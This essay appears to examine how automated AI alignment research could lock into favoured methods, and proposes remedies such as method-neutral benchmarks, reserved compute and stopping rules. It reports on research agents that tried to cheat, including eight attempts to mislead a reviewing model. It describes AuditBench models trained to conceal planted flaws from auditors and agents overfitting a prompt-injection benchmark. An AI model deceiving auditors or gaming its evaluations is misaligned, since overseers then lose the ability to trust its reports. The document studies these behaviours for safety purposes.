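*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) argues that benchmarking led AI research to settle on ever-larger deep learning models. As *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises their reasoning, benchmarks reward a few values such as accuracy, and deep networks reliably become more accurate as they grow. Approaches such as boosting, Bayesian networks and support vector machines faded rapidly after the boom in deep learning around 2014. When a high-status publication requires the best score yet, Koch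 and Peterson write, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods".

That describes the incentive well, but the fading of older approaches is weak evidence of harm, because deep networks worked better on images, speech and text. Boosting is still popular for tabular data, where it often matches or beats neural networks. The more serious problem is that ranking methods by accuracy leaves out other qualities. A method that is slightly less accurate but much easier to explain would come second on every leaderboard, and a researcher who cares more about explanation would have to persuade the field to score it.

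The usual alternative to an accuracy benchmark is a broader set of measures or another kind of judgement, and whether that is better depends on the goal. Individual benchmarks get replaced. For some years researchers tested new techniques on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and they moved to harder tests once nearly every technique scored well on it. The practice of ranking methods by one score has lasted much longer than any dataset, partly because each replacement is another benchmark.

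### Computer vision after 2012

The best-known case of fast replacement in AI depended on one of these benchmarks. Before 2012, most computer vision systems relied on hand-designed features. Experts wrote rules that turned an image into a list of numbers, for example by counting edges in each direction, and a fairly simple classifier learned from those numbers. Researchers had spent more than a decade refining these features, and many had built their careers on them. The alternative was a deep network that learned its own features from raw pixels.

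In the ImageNet competition, which ran from 2010 to 2017, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The organizers provided about 1.2 million labelled training images and kept the test labels secret. A program could make five guesses per image and was wrong if none of them matched the label. In 2012, a network called AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%, while the best entry from any other team had 26.2%. AlexNet had used some extra training images, but without them its error rate was still only 16.4%.

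The field then switched to deep learning very quickly. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats 2013 as the first year of the new paradigm. That year, most entries in the ImageNet competition used deep networks, and leading researchers founded a conference on deep learning. Much of the code for hand-designed features was method-bound and lost its use within a few years, but the images, labels and competition rules were method-neutral and remained in use.

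A common benchmark helped the newcomer here, although Koch and Peterson blame benchmarks for protecting incumbents. This was partly because a program only had to take in a photograph and return category names. The rules did not mention features, so a network that worked in a completely different way could enter without anyone changing the test. SAEBench could not score a method without SAE features unless the test was changed. The labels were also secret, so a sceptical expert's opinion of neural networks had no effect on the score.

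The size of the dataset mattered too. Deep networks need a lot of data to learn features that experts could otherwise supply, and earlier benchmarks often had only thousands of images. A field could have run fair comparisons on those benchmarks for years and kept choosing the older method. ImageNet was large enough for the network's advantage to appear, and a university team could by then afford the GPUs needed to train it.

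Finally, the gap was too large to dismiss. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) cites evidence that rankings often depend on the choice of test set, and that changing the random seed can shift results by more than a reported gain. Here the difference was almost 11 percentage points, while chance would typically move an error rate by only about 0.1 points on a test set of about 100,000 images. A new method that beat its rival by half a point would have been much easier to dismiss.

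Researchers had also accepted the test before they knew who would win. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and says minds began to change only after striking results on a benchmark that people broadly understood. Without such benchmarks, he thinks, acceptance might have taken many more years, and might not have come even by 2023. If he is right, the lack of a shared benchmark can preserve an old method, because supporters of each approach can choose tests that favor it.

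This is a strong reason not to treat every common benchmark as a cause of lock-in, but in 2012 both sides had the same goal of classifying images. A newcomer who thought accuracy on labelled photographs was the wrong goal would have gained nothing from entering. Someone who thinks an alignment benchmark measures the wrong thing is in the same position.

### What happens after a leading scientist dies

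Histories of single technologies rarely show what would have happened otherwise. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, came closer to showing this by studying the deaths of eminent life scientists. The title refers to Max Planck's remark that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. Of nearly 13,000 eminent scientists, 452 died while still active. The study compared what researchers published in these scientists' narrow subfields, before and after each death, with what they published in similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive. The timing of a premature death has little to do with how promising a subfield is, so any difference that appears afterward is probably an effect of the death.

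After a star scientist died, papers in the subfield by the star's former collaborators fell by roughly a fifth, while papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6% on average. These newcomers were mostly outsiders rather than the star's established rivals within the subfield. They drew on different earlier work, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

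This is better evidence that something other than the merit of ideas keeps people out of a field than any of the stories about technologies. The effect is modest, with outsiders publishing about 109 papers where they would otherwise have published 100. The study also can't show that the star's approach was worse than what replaced it. Some outsiders may have stayed away for good reason, such as expecting the star to solve the same problems first. And a subfield where a living star holds people back does not necessarily keep a bad method, since the star can be the person most willing to change it.

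### How far the cases carry over to automated research

Writers on lock-in discuss QWERTY because it is still in use. Far fewer people discuss the many early standards that disappeared, so the famous cases can't show how often an early lead becomes permanent. Liebowitz and Margolis list some standards that were replaced. For example, computers replaced typewriters, and DOS replaced the operating system CP/M before giving way to Windows. The five cases here don't provide a base rate either, because they were chosen for being well known, and one was included because its early standard was dropped.

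Whether the alternative was better is also disputed in the two cases that economists cite most. Mabrok's many examples from science have the same problem. He calls significance testing perhaps the clearest case of institutional lock-in in all of science, because journals ask for p-values, textbooks teach them, and switching to something like Bayesian statistics would burden everyone at once. That burden is real, but statisticians still disagree about whether Bayesian methods are better for most purposes. He also thinks geometric algebra would have served physics better than the vector calculus that students learn. Nobody can test this, because there is no century of physics in that notation to compare with the physics we have.

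Mabrok responds to the objection that science does have revolutions by arguing that they keep too much of the earlier science. For example, quantum mechanics gave up determinism but kept differential equations. The sceptical reading of the SAE story rests on a similar complaint. But every successful new theory keeps something, so if anything that survives counts as evidence of lock-in, no history could count against the lock-in claim.

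Automated researchers also differ from the people in these stories in ways that mostly weaken the analogy with QWERTY. A government typist needed over 100 hours to regain her old speed on a new keyboard. An agent can read the guide to an unfamiliar code library in minutes, and a laboratory can give the same guide to every copy. Employers had little reason to retrain typists who might leave, whereas a laboratory that prepares its agents for a new method keeps the benefit. In David's terms, agents are more like the keyboards, which were cheap to convert, than like the typists. Conversion is probably harder for the people who have to trust the results, the benchmarks that make old and new results comparable, and any regulations that name a method.

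Agents have no careers to protect, so whatever keeps outsiders away from a subfield while its star scientist is alive shouldn't affect them directly, though it may still affect the people who decide which projects get compute. Agents might also pick up a field's prejudices from what they read, as Chen and colleagues' agents may have done. An agent that knew computer vision only from the literature before 2012 would have found many reasons to improve hand-designed features.

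The effect of speed is harder to judge, because speed shortens both the period in which a standard forms and the time needed to test a rival. QWERTY went from about 5,000 machines to an industry standard in roughly fifteen years, and rivals could sell their own keyboards during that time. Agents sharing code might settle on a method in days, before anyone has proposed a rival. But when a test takes few resources, they can also reverse that choice in days, as they did with jailbreaks. Work that depends on very large training runs is more like building reactors, because faster coding does little to shorten it and few organisations will pay to build two designs to find out which is better.

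The table gives the answers for the five standards.

| Standard | What people had invested | Alternative | Was it better at the time? | What preserved or ended the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QWERTY keyboard | Few machines at first, then typists' training | The Ideal keyboard, later Dvorak's | Disputed; any advantage was probably small | Preserved by typists' skills, or by the lack of a clearly better rival |
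| Light-water reactors | Naval development, then operating experience and regulation | Gas-cooled, heavy-water and sodium-cooled reactors | Sodium was less reliable in submarines; disputed for power stations | Preserved by learning, shared technology and regulation |
| Ordinary processors and methods suited to them | Decades of hardware and software | Neural networks | Mostly not, on the hardware of the time | Ended by GPUs built for video games |
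| Accuracy benchmarks in machine learning | Datasets, scoring code and published scores | Broader measures and other kinds of judgement | Depends on the goal | Single datasets get replaced; the need for comparison preserves the practice |
| Hand-designed features in computer vision | Over a decade of research, code and expertise | Deep networks | Yes, once large datasets and GPUs were available | Ended by a large gap on a benchmark open to any method |

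## Ways to prepare for automation without fixing the method

When deep networks replaced hand-designed features in computer vision, much of the old code became useless, but researchers kept using the images and labels. This suggests testing anything people build for automated researchers by asking whether it would still be useful if everyone dropped the method they built it for.

| Asset | If people dropped the method | What it still fixes as success |
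|---|---|---|
| SAE training code | Useless without SAEs | Rebuilding activations from a few features |
| Preference pairs | Useful for other methods that learn from comparisons, but not for filtering pretraining data | Giving the answer that the judges preferred |
| Models with a known hidden flaw | Useful for any way of finding flaws | Finding the kind of flaw that somebody thought to plant |
| Held-out behavioural audits | Useful for any method that changes behaviour | Behaving well in the scenarios the auditor tries |
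| Written problem statements | Useful for any method | Solving the problem as its writers understood it |

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets two challenges for its research fund, the Alignment Project: preventing AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security even if they try to, and designing systems that don't try. Neither challenge specifies a method, so a proposal based on economics can compete with one based on interpretability.

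The last column matters as much as the test, because a laboratory with only method-neutral assets could change methods freely and still spend years trying to improve the wrong score.

### Models with hidden flaws

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to hide a flaw from an auditor. Each version has one of 14 flaws, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. The researchers planted each flaw using either example conversations that display it or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with a model, uses whatever auditing tool it has, and submits ten guesses, succeeding if any of them matches the planted flaw.

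The benchmark scores only the investigator's guesses, so it can test any auditing tool. With chat alone, the investigator found the flaw in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It has a second model write many openings in plain text, without the usual chat format, and shows the investigator how the flawed model continues them. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Unlike SAEBench, a benchmark like this can show that a favoured method isn't helping.

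The way researchers plant flaws in models affects which tools look good. On AuditBench models that had learned their flaw from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, interpretability tools, which look inside the model, raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models that had learned from conversations, they added only about one point. If the researchers had used only documents, interpretability would have looked better. They also trained every flaw into a finished model on purpose, so agents optimized to score well on AuditBench might become very good at detecting recent fine-tuning without getting better at finding flaws that arose by accident.

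The score also depends on the investigator, which was Claude Haiku 4.5. Some tools turned up good evidence when the researchers tested them alone, but the investigator used them too little or couldn't separate the evidence from noise. SAEs may therefore have scored poorly partly because of the investigator's limitations.

Behavioural audits similarly depend on their scenarios. When the investigator could read transcripts from Petri, it recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it recognised a flaw involving animal welfare in only 37 runs with the transcripts, compared with 60 without them. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that Petri's default scenarios mostly involve high-stakes sabotage. New scenarios are fairly easy to write, so a laboratory can correct this problem once somebody notices it.

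### Getting agents to try different things

Giving each agent a different starting direction takes little effort, since someone only has to write a few vague suggestions. In April, the extra variety lasted when the directions were vague, but in August it vanished within about 20 proposals when agents received complete methods. A laboratory should therefore probably assign areas to its agents and let them work there for a while before they compare scores. The delay may make the agents less effective, though, since during development Wen and colleagues got the best performance when every agent could browse a local copy of all the others' findings. Because people choose the directions, the search may also cover only areas they already know about, so one or two agents could start without any direction.

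A novelty filter has another model reject proposals that it rates as unsurprising. It also wastes little work, because an agent whose proposal is rejected loses one iteration and can try again. In August it made the winning methods more surprising, with mixed effects on safety. The main risk is that agents learn to describe ordinary ideas in surprising language. Of the 39 cheating attempts that Chen and colleagues confirmed, eight tried to mislead the model that reviewed proposals, and that reviewer was enforcing fairly clear rules, whereas "surprising" is a much vaguer criterion. A filter that checks whether the team has used the same method family in its last 40 attempts would be harder to fool and more relevant to lock-in.

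Agents could also read different things. Taking away the literature survey may lower scores, though the evidence is one run per condition, and agents would still remember the standard methods from their training. Dividing the survey among agents might work better. Four agents each wrote one part of the August survey: general training methods, methods for the specific failure, the causes and measurement of the failure, and recent work in neighbouring fields. Every researcher could read all four parts. A laboratory could instead give one agent only the part about causes, which should contain fewer ready-made methods, though that agent would waste some time rediscovering known ones. Nobody seems to have tried dividing a survey this way yet.

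### Reserving compute and people

None of this helps a promising idea that needs six weeks of work before it scores well. Throughout those six weeks, the next hour would look better spent on the established method. Reserving a share of compute and labour for such ideas avoids that comparison. In the switching example, the laboratory with the doubled pipeline lost very little from a 10% side bet, and the one with the original pipeline gained from it. The April project cost about $18,000, so a tenth would be $1,800, which pays for about 80 agent-hours at $22 an hour, or roughly one agent out of nine.

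Another agent running short experiments would not help approaches that need long training runs, which probably include reinforcement learning. It may be better to use the reserve for a few long runs on a larger model. The reserve should also include people's time, because somebody has to work out whether an odd result means anything.

It's hard to keep a reserve for exploration, because a manager under pressure can label a new SAE variant as exploration. One safeguard is to bar reserved projects from using the main method's training code or its score.

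The founders of Resolution, a new alignment nonprofit, worry about this problem in their own organisation. They come from UK AISI and Timaeus, which applies learning theory to alignment. They believe that most safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", and that urgent work draws people in even when a company has promised them freedom to pursue alternatives. Their remedy is to give a few research directors substantial control over direction and hiring in their own areas. This protects an approach from monthly comparisons with its rivals, but it can also prolong one that should end. The founders gave no figures for their claim about AI companies, and they were raising money for an alternative when they made it.

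### Retiring scores and stopping work

A benchmark can stop being informative when models reach its maximum score. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark only if it had at least 25 separately graded examples and the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9. A laboratory could apply the same limits to its current best model every three months and retire any benchmark that no longer meets them.

A method can also raise the score on one benchmark without improving results on others. In one experiment, a team of agents optimised the score on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or tool result that the model reads. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the agents had never seen, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. Rerunning the leading methods on unfamiliar benchmarks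 at scheduled reviews would catch this.

Revising a score can make room for new methods too. When Chen and colleagues moved on to auditing ten failures at once, their geometric mean would have given too many methods a zero, so they changed it. If a method improves $k$ of $n$ failures and closes a fraction $c_i$ of the gap on each of those, the new score is

$$\frac{k}{n}\,(c_1 c_2 \cdots c_k)^{1/k}$$

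Suppose an unfamiliar method closes 0.6 of the gap on two benchmarks and leaves a third unchanged. The old score is zero, and the new one is $\frac{2}{3} \times 0.6 = 0.4$. The agents would now have a reason to continue with the method.

Replacing a score breaks comparisons with earlier results, although rerunning a few old methods restores most of them. A bigger concern is that a laboratory might retire a score because its results are embarrassing. This is harder to do if the laboratory sets the date and criteria for retiring a score in advance and reports the old score alongside the new one for a few more months.

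Stopping rules apply the same idea to methods. Before any results arrive, the team writes down what would make it give up. The August agents already had to freeze a description of each method before training, so one more sentence would cost nothing. Some of the August results suggest where a rule might help. For two failures, the researchers ran Petri audits on methods from different parts of the leaderboard. Lower audit scores are safer:

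| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the safety gain came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. If that is typical, a team could stop once another 50 methods have raised the score without improving the audit results, and spend the remaining budget on another method family. Chen and colleagues treat the pattern as an open question because they audited only four methods for each failure.

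A strict rule can also make a team drop a good method too soon. Kirgis and colleagues' agents gave up on several approaches after small tests, and a strict rule would have made that worse. Established and new methods therefore need different rules. The team could limit how long an established method may continue without a better audit result, and require a minimum amount of work before anyone drops a new one.

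### Keeping people on vague questions

Wen and colleagues argue that when researchers work on well-specified problems, they have less time for vaguer, riskier work that needs human judgement more. The difference in hourly cost also supports handing the well-specified problems to agents. An August agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, while the human researchers received $150.

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, thinks the main bottleneck is turning vague concerns into precise questions. For example, someone has to define deceptive alignment precisely enough to write a test and be confident that it measures the right thing. He expects AI to make this work perhaps twice as fast, but he doesn't expect it to take over judging which definition is right within 18 months. He recommends that funders support researchers who are good at choosing directions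 instead of people who carry out specified experiments. People would then work on the questions and scores, which a well-built harness prevents agents from changing.

Africa admits that there is little quantitative evidence about how well AI can do this. When he wrote in March 2026, the best model had solved 37.5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level math problems, up from about 10% a few months earlier. But those problems are precisely stated, so solving them doesn't show that a model can choose a good question.

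People who stop running experiments may also lose the knowledge they need to supervise them. In one of Chanin's runs, a bug kept the experiment from testing anything, but Claude confidently concluded that the idea had failed. It found the mistake only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running.

### Funding for agendas outside the large laboratories

Some approaches will never get a reserved share of a company's resources. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues for funding them elsewhere because it is important to support research that would matter even if today's dominant methods don't scale as expected. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million, about a fifth of the fund's total, and says its money doesn't influence which projects get funded.

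UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants in February 2026, after more than 800 teams had applied. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how people could govern AI systems using incentives and control over what the systems remember. Researchers at Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose results should be easier to predict. Neither project is a variant of RLHF or SAEs.

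That announcement also promised another round in the summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Members of the team that ran the fund have joined Resolution, but it is unclear whether their move is connected to the change in plans.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The full amount is more than four times what the Alignment Project awarded in its first round, and it includes a small budget for funding other groups. Resolution admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers who could found new organisations.

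The sources of this money overlap. FAR.AI, another safety research nonprofit, secured over $30 million in 2025, and its main supporters include Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Schmidt Sciences also backs the Alignment Project. If a few funders share a mistaken view of which approaches are promising, their mistake will affect many independent groups.

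The form of a grant can also favor particular methods. In August, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning models. These credits fail the test for method-neutral assets because they are useful to people who want to fine-tune a model, but not to a theorist or someone who wants to change pretraining.

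### A review of one pipeline

Automated search over SAE variants is a good pipeline to apply these measures to, because it takes few resources and works well, but nobody knows whether its results matter. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin ran such a search by repeatedly telling Claude to follow a task file.

Much of this is worth keeping. The loop and its written reports would work for any method that trains quickly. Researchers can use the artificial data to score any method that detects when a known feature is present, including the logistic-regression probe Chanin used for comparison. The data contains only activations, so it doesn't work for scoring methods that decompose a network's weights.

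The score needs replacing because Claude has already reached an F1 of 0.97, above the 0.9 limit at which a review would retire a benchmark. A commenter reported that his own Claude agents reached 0.989 with a different technique. Chanin plans to build a suite of artificial models with varied properties, and he should probably hide some of them from the agents.

Chanin also agrees with a commenter who warned that a lot of automated research will end up repeatedly picking variants that scored well by chance. If 150 variants are equally good and random variation typically moves each score by 0.01, the highest-scoring one will still look about 0.026 better than average. Retraining the top few with new random seeds would remove most of this false advantage.

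The agents should also start from different methods. One could begin with older dictionary-learning algorithms and another with methods that need no dictionary, such as the Jacobian lens. Some could work without access to the record of earlier attempts.

Finally, the pipeline needs a result that would end it. AuditBench is a reasonable test because people can describe its task without mentioning SAEs. It is also fairer to SAEs than a test on known concepts, since nobody tells the investigator what to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues released versions of their models based on Qwen 3 14B, which would make training new SAEs cheaper than on a model with 70 billion parameters. Before the search begins, the team could agree on this rule:

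1. After three months, train the three best variants and the best older SAE on the Qwen models, with several random seeds.
2. Give each SAE to the same investigator, and also run the investigator with chat alone.
3. If no variant beats both the older SAE and chat alone by at least 5 percentage points, stop searching for variants.

With 16 runs on each of 56 models, the difference between two tools typically varies by a little over 2 points by chance, and by more if runs on the same model tend to succeed or fail together. A gain of less than 5 points would therefore be weak evidence that one tool is better.

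If the variants fail, the investigator might be at fault, so the team should also check directly whether the SAE's output contains evidence of the flaw. If it does, the next step is to help the investigator use that evidence. If it doesn't, the agents should move to another method. Trying another hundred variants isn't the obvious next step in either case.

This test would be expensive. Chanin estimates that properly evaluating one change with SAEBench can easily cost over $1,000, which he couldn't justify as an independent researcher. A team should set aside money for validation at the start, because the search is cheap enough to produce far more variants than the team can afford to check.

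### What exploration costs

Most of these measures take effort away from methods that already work. A better defence against prompt injection protects users of current AI systems right away, while most of the approaches a reserve supports will fail. If Hobbhahn's critical period lasts only a few months, an approach that needs two years of development can't help during it. A laboratory that expects so short a period should put nearly all its effort into its current methods.

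Laboratories can to some extent share the work of exploring other methods with outside researchers, as long as someone funds the outside work and the laboratories follow it. OpenAI, for example, devotes much of its own alignment effort to scalable methods that need frontier models and a lot of compute, and argues that companies have no advantage in many other kinds of research.

Novelty is also a poor guide to quality. UK AISI sought new approaches but rejected more than nine in ten applications, though presumably this was partly because money was limited. In an example from Wen and colleagues, estimating how likely each training label is to be correct sounds elegant but might work less well than simple self-distillation. If a novelty filter steers agents away from ordinary methods, they will sometimes miss the best one.

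Checking the work may be the hardest problem. Agents given vague questions could write hundreds of plausible papers that nobody can evaluate, and a laboratory might abandon a working method for one that merely sounds better. Resolution hopes to reduce this risk by combining theory with experiments, so that a false result has to pass two different kinds of check. Its founders concede that their proofs will cover only simplified cases and that mistakes in work relying on research taste can be very hard to catch. Where neither check is possible, adding agents mostly increases the amount people have to read, and a laboratory may do better to spend its reserve on a few good researchers.
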